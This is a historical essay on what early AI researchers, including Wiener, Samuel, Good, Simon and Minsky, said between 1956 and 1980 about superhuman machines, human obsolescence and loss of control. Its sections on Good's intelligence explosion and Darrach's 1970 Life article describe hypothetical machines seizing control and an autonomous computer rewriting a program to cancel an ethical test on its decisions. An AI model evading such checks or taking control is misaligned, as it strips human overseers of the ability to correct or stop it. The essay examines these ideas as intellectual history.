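# What AI's founders said about superhuman machines and human obsolescence, 1956 to 1980

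## The founders of AI and the first argument about machine control, 1956 to 1965

Artificial intelligence got its name as a field in 1956, when a small group of American mathematicians, engineers and social scientists met to discuss how machines might do things that seemed to require human intelligence. Over the next quarter century, several of them predicted in lectures, journals and mass-market magazines that machines would match people and then surpass them, and some raised the possibility that people would lose control of the machines. Some of these remarks survive in the researchers' own papers and others only in a journalist's account, so any judgment of how seriously they took loss of control depends a good deal on which statements one trusts.

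The founders here are the people who set up the field in the 1950s and 1960s. John McCarthy, a mathematician, named the field and later ran the AI laboratory at Stanford. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells, and went on to lead AI research at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, writing programs that also served as theories of human thinking. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, built up the field in Britain. Edward Fredkin, a programmer who later became a professor at MIT, joined them in the 1960s. Neither Michie nor Fredkin attended the 1956 workshop.

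### The Dartmouth workshop

The workshop took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where McCarthy was then teaching. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called for a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

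The conjecture does not limit machines to human ability. The proposal even listed self-improvement among its seven topics, on the grounds that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and said that some schemes for doing this deserved further study. It did not discuss what might happen if a machine improved itself beyond its designers' abilities.

McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for to fund the summer, that most participants came for short periods which did not all overlap, and that they did no real joint work. The only results participants brought from running programs were from Samuel's checkers player and the Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation.

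### The Logic Theorist and heuristic search

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A program could in principle find a proof by generating every valid sequence of steps from the axioms until one ended in the theorem, but there are too many sequences for this to be practical. If each step allows ten choices and the proof takes ten steps, there are ten billion sequences to try.

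Newell, Simon and Shaw had the program work backward from the theorem instead. Given a formula to prove, it first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the formula by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the formula, and then tried to prove A, which might be easier. To prove that A implies C, it could also find a known result "A implies B" and then try to prove that B implies C. It used rough tests of similarity between formulas to choose which known results to try. Rules of thumb like these are called heuristics. They let a program search only the promising possibilities, but it may discard the one path that works.

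The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia*, all of them elementary, and failed on the other 14. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long Fortune article by the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964), reports that at least one of the program's proofs was shorter and more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The program's creators were impressed that the method did not seem specific to logic. Breaking a problem into subproblems and following the likeliest ones looked like a fair description of how people think about almost anything, and Newell and Simon soon built a General Problem Solver along the same lines. Simon made his ten-year predictions in 1957, a year after the first proofs.

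Samuel's checkers program faced the same explosion of possibilities, which Burck put at 10<sup>40</sup> choices in a game. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It learned in two ways, by storing past positions and how they had turned out, and by adjusting how it scored new ones. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who had programmed it. He had supplied the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter in the game. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a position.

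### Surpassing, replacing and escaping

Results like these encouraged three claims about the future, which later writers have often confused. The first is that machines will become superhuman, surpassing people at intellectual work in general and not just at checkers. The second is that people will become obsolete, no longer needed for work or thought because machines do both better. The third is that people will lose control of the machines they depend on, no longer able to direct, correct or switch them off.

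Someone can expect superhuman machines without expecting human obsolescence or loss of control. Minsky told Fortune's readers in 1964 that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people, but that alone doesn't imply that machines would be in charge. A superhuman machine might follow instructions faithfully, and people might keep working because they wanted to or because they preferred to deal with one another. People could also become obsolete without losing control, like a retired owner whose business runs well without him but who can still close it.

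People can lose control to machines that are not superhuman. Burck sorted the public's worries into three: mass unemployment, a humiliating inferiority, and a temptation to hand over moral and social decisions because a computer's answers look so clean. In the third case, people give up control to a machine that makes those decisions worse than they would. The most careful warning of the period, which came from outside the circle of founders, also did not assume superhuman intelligence.

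### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal Science published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed a popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. People found the saying reassuring because they took it to mean that a machine's makers would always control it and could intervene whenever they liked.

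Wiener granted that people could probably understand the elements of any machine's behavior eventually, but he objected that they might do so too late. A driver who needs a second to react may hit a wall before reacting, and a machine that acts much faster than its operators can finish a task before they understand how it is doing it. They can still criticize the machine in theory, but by then the criticism has no practical use. He wrote that this holds even when machines do not surpass human intelligence in any way.

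Wiener argued that learning made the problem worse. By his account, the checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and so had partly escaped its maker's effective control. As a machine revises its own policy, the designer loses track of how it reaches its conclusions. Wiener compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense where the limbs are, and so falls over. An off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

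The second fault in the bottle factory example is the instruction, since the machine did what its owner told it to do. Wiener compared this to old stories about magic, such as the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a wish comes true literally and ruins the person who made it. He applied the point to war. No one can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, its makers must be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

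Wiener also made a less rigorous argument in the article. He wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As machines came to operate at a higher level, the day when they dominated their masters would draw nearer. This sounds like a contest of wills, which made it easier for his critics to attack than the bottle factory example.

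### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960, using Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. In the main part of the reply, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces nothing that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer set. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

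Samuel explained the constructive half of his case more fully to Burck four years later. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, and machines that would design more powerful machines. But he argued that a machine would do none of this until a person had shown it how, which would take more understanding than the machine displayed. People would therefore stay in control. He allowed one apparent exception, an artificial brain as complex as the human one, which might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

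Samuel's reply answers Wiener's passage about slaves. If machines have no wills, they cannot resent their masters or plot against them. But it does not answer Wiener's main argument, which does not depend on machines having wills. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out its instructions exactly, and Samuel was offering exact obedience as reassurance. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they also take instructions literally. Samuel comes close to conceding the point when he mentions subsidiary intentions, since a programmer who specifies a goal and some rules for pursuing it may not foresee every intermediate aim that follows from them.

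Samuel's point about speed weakens his own defense. He told Burck that the checkers program beat him without using any knowledge he could not have had. It won by doing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This is a good reason not to call the program wiser than its author, but it is also Wiener's premise, almost word for word. Samuel did not explain how someone who needs years to follow an analysis could correct it in seconds.

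Samuel's best argument is that control grows with understanding, because nobody can build a cleverer machine without understanding more about intelligence. If that were so, the gap Wiener described between what a machine does and what its designer understands would tend to close. The checkers program complicates this argument, though. Samuel understood its learning procedure thoroughly, but he could build it without knowing beforehand which weights it would settle on.

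Samuel's dilemma about magic and free will did not persuade even his fellow founders Newell and Simon. Burck reported that they thought a person was no more and no less determinate than a computer, with genes and experience in place of a program. They accepted the alternative that Samuel had presented as absurd.

Samuel never changed his position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment of the computers of 1981, but Wiener's warning concerned machines that act faster and learn more than those did. Twenty uneventful years with weaker machines provide little evidence about it.

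### Good's intelligence explosion

Both men were arguing about machines that people design. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what would happen once machines did the designing. He lectured in December 1958 at IBM, Samuel's employer, which issued the text the following June. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for about $100 million and set it to work on designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work.

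Good said that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected little warning, because no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, so the world might pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. For that reason he favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would slow the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which from 1959 means between about 1972 and 1989. He thought the odds were better than even that someone would build one within a century.

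Good gave talks on the famous version of the argument in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft that April, amended it in May 1964 and published it in 1965 as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

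An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be far better at design than any human, so the claim that needs defending is that someone will build one. Good defended it briefly. The British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, doubling the cost would probably give them an ultraintelligent one. He offered no evidence for that figure. He also left open whether each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which could make progress slow down instead of exploding.

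Good's position on control was more open to objection than it had been in 1959. His proviso relies on the machine to explain how to keep it under control, and anyone who accepts the explanation must already trust the machine. Yet Good had no doubt about going ahead. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued one, half in jest, at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, while admitting that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

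Good and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether builders must understand what they build. Samuel was confident because he believed they must. Good had suggested in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and in 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Later practice has favored Good on this point, since engineers now train large, capable neural networks whose inner workings they understand only in part.

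## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon made four predictions about computers in a speech at the Pittsburgh banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He expected them to come true within ten years. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions in business and the armed services, such as how much stock a warehouse should hold. Simon had worked out the content of the speech with Allen Newell, and the society's journal published it under both their names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In a note, they compared themselves to the biblical Jacob and Esau, one supplying the voice and the other the hands.

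Simon told the audience that the real inventor of the digital computer was the economist Adam Smith. *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the story. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of every number up to 200,000, and realized that he would die before finishing them, even with three or four skilled helpers. He came across Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Charles Babbage later saw that machinery could take over the clerical steps. Simon enjoyed the joke at the expense of physicists and engineers, but the story also suited his argument, because he was about to claim that machines could take over executive judgment too.

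### Ill-structured problems

Simon called a problem well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers, and solve it with known techniques that are feasible to compute. He called all other problems ill-structured. In extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, he gave several reasons why a problem might be ill-structured. The important variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of an educational system. Often there is no practical algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that is sure to reach the answer.

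Simon said that most of the decisions executives face, and most of the very important ones, lie toward the ill-structured end. Operations research had therefore helped the production-scheduling clerk more than the board of directors, who still relied on judgment and intuition.

Simon thought heuristics would let computers solve ill-structured problems. People routinely solve such problems without an algorithm, and Simon and Newell believed they do it by heuristic search. If intuition consists of this kind of search, a programmer can write down the rules and a computer can follow them. Simon said that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning.

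He admitted that these were very strong assertions and that there were still very few successful examples. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. His main example was the Logic Theorist.

The Logic Theorist was weaker evidence than it looked. Its problems involved symbols rather than numbers, but they had exact rules and an exact goal, since it is always clear when a proof is finished. The program didn't show how a machine would deal with a vague goal. The problems also didn't need heuristics. Within a few years the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used none and proved all the theorems set for the Logic Theorist in under five minutes. A feasible algorithm existed, so Simon's best example of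 an ill-structured problem was nearly well-structured.

Vague goals also matter for control, as Wiener's bottle factory illustrates. Simon saw that many of the most important goals in management are hard to state. He considered this a reason computers had not yet reached the boardroom, but not a danger once they did.

### The four predictions

Simon based his predictions on the existing programs and the speed of research. He said that within ten years:

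1. a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most psychological theories would be written as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about the features of such programs.

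He then claimed more broadly that the world already contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Their abilities would grow rapidly, he predicted, until "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Simon's ten-year limit applied only to the four predictions. He never said how far ahead the "visible future" was, though people often combine the two claims, as if he had promised a human-level machine by 1967. "Coextensive" also referred to the range of problems, and a machine could attempt every kind of problem that people attempt and still do many of them worse. Still, Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, thought Simon sounded optimistic about getting highly general machines within a few decades. That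 seems right, given what Simon expected in the first ten years.

### Bellman and Dreyfus

The first published attack came within months from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation who had invented dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions in stages. In a letter to the journal, quoted in part in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, Bellman offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The joke is that a prediction that something will happen can always come true later. This is a little unfair to Simon, whose predictions had a deadline and so could be proved wrong.

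Bellman had a better objection to Simon's vocabulary. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without stating carefully what those words mean when applied to machines, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summed up his charges, that they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each. They said they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

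This was consistent with their view of their programs as theories of human thinking, but it made the claim harder to defend. In 1957 the machines that supposedly thought in the human sense could prove elementary theorems and play rudimentary chess. The predictions do not depend on this dispute, because one can tell whether a computer has beaten the chess champion without deciding whether it thinks.

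In December 1965, when most of the ten years had passed, RAND published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. The paper made the predictions famous as an example of hype. Dreyfus (1965) began with Simon's forecasts and compared them with what programs had done since. He found a pattern of early success, great optimism and then unexpected difficulty.

Chess was Dreyfus's main example. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had played legal but poor chess on a reduced board, and a year later one at IBM played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon published a description of their own program in 1958, before they had finished debugging it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus complained that the three men kept quiet about its defeats, and that Simon later announced a program for "highly creative" endgames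 but mentioned only in passing that it was limited to positions in which one side keeps giving check. Dreyfus wrote that by 1965 no program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus was just as hard on the theorem prediction. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the program had proved an elementary theorem, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that Pappus had published the same proof in about 300 AD. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, had claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by then.

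Dreyfus's record of the delays was damaging, but Simon conceded nothing. Three years before the deadline, he had told Burck that the forecast was still justified and that computers would one day solve countless problems too ill-structured for people. After Dreyfus's paper appeared, Simon called it garbage and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He called the charges against Simon defamatory and Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle.

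Papert had a point about the explanation. Dreyfus argued that people rely on forms of information processing that digital programs cannot have, such as a marginal awareness of the whole board that draws a chess player's attention to the right area. He said that significant progress in areas that needed them would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only known prototype was the brain. He soon lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT, and protested that he had never said computers could not play chess. Dreyfus was right that the predictions would not come true by 1967, but he was wrong about what digital computers would eventually do, and the later history of chess went against his theory.

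### How the predictions turned out

By November 1967, no computer had become chess champion or produced an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. It didn't take the title, but Simon had allowed for rules that kept machines out, so it seems fair to count this as a late success. Simon had expected heuristics that imitated human thinking to win, whereas Deep Blue depended heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions very fast.

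The theorem prediction arguably came true a few months earlier, 29 years after Simon's deadline. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem that dated from the 1930s. The conjecture says that a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The result was new, though people can disagree about how important it is. A strict reader might also object to the word "discover", because a person had posed the question and the program supplied the proof.

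The music prediction cannot be clearly judged true or false at any date, because Simon did not say which critics had to approve, how many, or what would count as considerable value. He already had one favorable opinion in 1957, from "a competent judge" who found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. If one sympathetic critic is enough, the prediction was nearly true when he made it, but if the music must have an established place in the repertoire, people can argue about it indefinitely.

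The prediction about psychology is also a matter of judgment, but there is more evidence for judging it. Most psychological theories were plainly not programs in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place for early converts, was running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, of which 56 were spent on debugging and maintenance. After personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, psychologists widely accepted the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. This partly fits Simon's second option, qualitative statements about programs. But he most wanted theories that were programs, and he insisted that a program is itself a theory, just as a set of differential equations is in physics. Much of psychology uses the computer only as a metaphor.

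In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He said he would make them again in the equivalent position, for the same reasons.

"Highly successful" seems too generous. By then computers had won at chess and proved the Robbins conjecture, but about three decades late, and the music and psychology predictions were open to argument. His confidence makes more sense if he was judging what he had said computers would be able to do, which many people had thought impossible, rather than when they would do it. He blamed some of the delay on hardware, telling Creative Computing (1983) that computers had become cheap and powerful enough to make many AI methods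 cost-effective only in the previous five or ten years. But the deadline was part of the prediction, and anyone who relied on it to plan a career or a company would have been badly misled.

### What would be left for people

Simon ended the 1957 address by considering what would happen to people once machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. He thought they would have to rethink their role in the world. He took comfort that the same research would teach people how their own minds worked, and he hoped this understanding would come first, so that they would know what they wanted before they had such powerful means of getting it. He did not ask whether people would still be able to direct the machines or switch them off.

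In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser quotes, he also predicted that people would keep their jobs because of comparative advantage. Writers usually quote the line alone, which makes it sound like a forecast of human obsolescence by 1980.

The principle is that work goes to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 1,000 invoices or load two trucks, while a person can check ten invoices or load one truck. The machine is better at both, but it could check 500 invoices in the time it takes to load a truck, while the person could check only ten. The firm therefore does best by having the person load the trucks. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs in rough physical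 surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where customers want to deal with a human being face to face.

Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon was predicting anything like a human-level machine. That inference is doubtful, because a person can have a comparative advantage even over a machine that is better at everything, as in the truck example. Simon said machines would be technologically able to do any work, but that people would still do some of it for economic reasons. His technical forecast should therefore be taken literally, and it failed, since no such machine existed in 1980.

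The context shows that Simon expected people to remain employed even when machines were superior to them. But his argument has a gap, because comparative advantage determines which jobs people do, not what those jobs pay. If a machine can load two trucks an hour and the firm can rent as many machines as it likes, it will pay a person no more than half the machine's hourly rent to load one truck. If machines became cheap enough, that could be less than the person needs to live on.

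Simon also expected people to spend somewhat less time on an organization's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it. They would stay in charge only if they could tell when the system was going wrong and correct it in time. In the same year, Wiener published his reasons for doubting they could.

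## Minsky, Life magazine and the remark about pets

The founders' most quoted remark about losing control of machines comes from an article about a robot, published on 20 November 1970 in Life, a mass-market American magazine. The reporter quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that once computers had taken control, they might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Minsky denied at least part of what the article attributed to him, and other researchers accused the reporter of making things up.

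### The robot and the forecast

Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) describes a visit to the Stanford Research Institute in California, where engineers had built a box on wheels with a camera for an eye. A computer in a nearby room controlled it. Darrach wrote that after a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform, the robot rolled down the corridor at about four miles an hour, stopped at each open door and found the platform in the fourth room. Its wheels were too small for the climb, so it pushed a ramp against the platform, drove up and pushed the block off.

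Minsky told Darrach "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years (between 1973 and 1978) there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

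Darrach wrote that he checked the forecast with other researchers. He reported that many found the timetable a little wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all agreed that such a machine would come. His account is hard to reconcile with a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only about a quarter expected human-level machines within 20 years.

### How people would lose control

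Several pages later, Darrach set out an argument about how people might lose control of their computers. He presented some steps as direct quotations from Minsky, paraphrased him for others, and wrote the rest in his own voice.

Darrach began with his own claim that American industry, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail and the distribution of food would face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers. He expected this dependence to grow. Unnamed AI experts, he wrote, believed that economic planners would gradually delegate nearly complete control of the economy to computers. Diplomats would come to rely on machines that predicted Soviet policy. The Department of Defense might have to let machines direct military policy, because they were cheaper and reacted faster. In his account, people come to rely on machines for decisions that affect their survival without deciding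 to give up control.

Darrach then asked what guarantee people would have that the machines would act in their interests. In his paraphrase, Minsky answered that there would be none unless people provided it. That would be hard, since people have never managed to guarantee that their own decisions serve their interests.

Darrach takes the next step in the argument himself, without attributing it to anyone. He writes that programmers could make a supercomputer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but that an autonomous computer could presumably write a program that cancelled the test. The computer would not need malice to do this, only enough creativity to get around an external restraint. Life's designers set the line about malice in large type with a quotation mark, as if someone had said it to Darrach.

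Darrach called a computer autonomous if it wrote its own programs. He thought one was already under development at Stanford, where the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had grown tired of reprogramming their computer for each new chemistry problem. They were teaching it to write the programs itself, and Lederberg was convinced the method would work in any field. Darrach acknowledged that many computer scientists regarded talk of autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", but he dismissed most of them as hardware engineers.

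Unlike the machine in Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by carrying out a bad instruction, Darrach's machine gets rid of a good one. Darrach did not say clearly why it would do so, but he later imagined a computer that "rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation". A machine built to run an economy efficiently would have a reason to remove a test that kept blocking its most efficient plans. A machine whose main aim was to serve people would have no such reason, but its makers would have to state that aim correctly, which is the problem Wiener had raised.

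According to Darrach, "the men at Project MAC", the MIT computing project where Minsky worked, reasoned that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one able to design and build a far more intelligent computer, and so on indefinitely, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He quoted Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Darrach himself added that people could check on their computers from time to time, but that the larger ones were already difficult to monitor and future ones might be far too complex.

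Darrach asked why people couldn't just unplug a machine that got out of hand. He quoted Minsky as replying that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, who were only about three years behind in AI, would then have the United States at their mercy.

This is the best step in the argument, and it goes further than Wiener did. Wiener worried that operators would not know when to use the off switch. In Minsky's version they know, but shutting the machine down would do too much harm because the country depends on its work, and having a rival makes a shutdown even more dangerous. The argument does not require a machine that is superhuman or able to rewrite its own instructions. It fails only if the country has kept some other way of doing the machine's work, and Darrach did not discuss whether it would.

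Darrach paraphrased Minsky and Seymour Papert as believing that people would have to solve the control problem before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. He then quoted Minsky on what could happen otherwise. Once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". "If we're lucky," Minsky went on, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

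In context, the remark is a warning about what might follow if people handed over vital systems too early, and being a pet is the lucky outcome. Near the end of the article, Minsky says he has warned the Pentagon, which was paying for most AI research, "again and again" that the field was entering dangerous country.

Minsky's quoted words cover the spiral, the off switch and the pets, as well as his earlier comment that "man's limited mind" might be unable to control such machines. The passages on growing dependence, overriding ethical instructions and the failure of monitoring are Darrach's own words. In the quotations, Minsky fears losing control but never explains why a machine would act against people's interests.

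### Simon on leisure and Quillian on loyalty

Herbert Simon expressed a milder worry in the article. Minsky had said that automating routine work and low-grade thinking could "rehumanize" people, and Darrach took this to mean that billions of them could spend most of their time as they pleased. Simon replied that the Puritan work ethic might "crumble too fast", so that masses of people would succumb to "the diseases of leisure". This worry concerns human obsolescence rather than machines disobeying people. It differs from Simon's 1960 forecast that people would keep their jobs, but he need not have changed his mind, since he said only that the work ethic might crumble too fast.

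Darrach also asked Minsky whether machines had made the human brain outmoded. "And why not?" Minsky replied, adding that the brain is just a computer that happens to be made of meat. Darrach noticed that Minsky was smiling. If the exchange took place, Minsky seems to have enjoyed provoking his visitor, and he may have made the remark about pets in the same spirit.

Darrach's article ends with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom Darrach consulted in the hope of cheering up. Quillian hoped that people and the ultimate machines would work together without conflict. But if people had to choose sides, he said, his loyalties would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

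Quillian was saying that he might not mind if the machines won, not predicting that they would. In the pets remark, losing control is a disaster that people might survive, whereas Quillian judged the outcome by which side was more worth preserving. Darrach's reporting is the only source for his words, as it is for Simon's.

### How far to trust Darrach

Some of Darrach's mistakes are easy to check. Muehlhauser points out that he misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach claimed that with the right equipment and basic instructions, the robot could travel around the moon for months without guidance, collecting rocks and deciding to lay plank bridges over crevices. Daniel Crevier, who published a history of AI in 1993, wrote that the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

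Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, made a more serious charge. He told Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think* (1979), that Darrach had written about things he never saw, including the trip down the hall, and that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Raphael said his group had trusted Darrach and spent a lot of time with him, but never demonstrated anything for him. They were moving from one computer system to another during his visit.

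The robot's history fits Raphael's account. *1967*, a page about Shakey on the history website Cyberneticzoo, has photographs dated 7 October 1969 in which the robot pushes a ramp to a platform, drives up it and pushes a box off. According to Raphael's later book, which the page summarizes, the group finished the first version of Shakey late in 1969 and had replaced practically everything but the vehicle by the end of 1971. So Shakey had done the task, but a visitor in 1970 could easily have arrived when it was out of action. Darrach may have worked from photographs, film or conversation and written the scene as if he had been there.

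A reporter who invents a scene might also invent a quotation. But Raphael could speak with authority only about what happened at his own institute, and Darrach talked with Minsky about MIT's work and Minsky's opinions. Raphael also made two different accusations. One was quoting out of context, which means that someone did say the words, even if the reporter changed their meaning.

McCorduck reported that Minsky was so angry that he wrote a long rebuttal and denied "quotations attributed to him". Crevier wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the forecast of three to eight years as soon as he saw it in print, and sent out a letter denouncing the article. Minsky denied the forecast again in an interview published in 1997, saying it was "made up".

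Minsky's first denial is more credible because it came in 1970, before the forecast had failed. By 1978 anyone would have wanted to disown the forecast. He did have other reasons to be embarrassed in 1970, since the article had him complaining in a national magazine that the people who funded the field's research did not understand it.

No published text of the rebuttal seems to exist. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether Minsky denied the remark about pets. McCorduck refers to "quotations" in the plural, which could include it, and a long rebuttal probably dealt with more than one sentence. But Crevier and the 1997 interview record specific denials only of the forecast.

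### What Minsky said elsewhere

Minsky's signed and public statements from the 1960s are a better guide to his views. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon's group agreed. On a panel the same year, he said it was possible that the IBM 704, with a larger memory, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. The 704 was slow even by the standards of the decade that followed. If it was nearly good enough, researchers mostly lacked the right program, and they might find that suddenly.

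Elsewhere, Minsky predicted later dates than the one in Life, both in the 1990s. He told Fortune in 1964 that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years. In his 1967 textbook *Computation*, which Muehlhauser quotes, he was "convinced" that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If he made the forecast in Life, he had cut his estimate from about a generation to as little as three years, and he never gave so short an estimate under his own name.

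Darrach's article also contains evidence against the forecast. That autumn Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make clear that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. It would be odd for Minsky to start with nursery rhymes and expect a machine to read Shakespeare as early as 1973. He may have been bolder in conversation than in print, but the denial of the forecast is believable.

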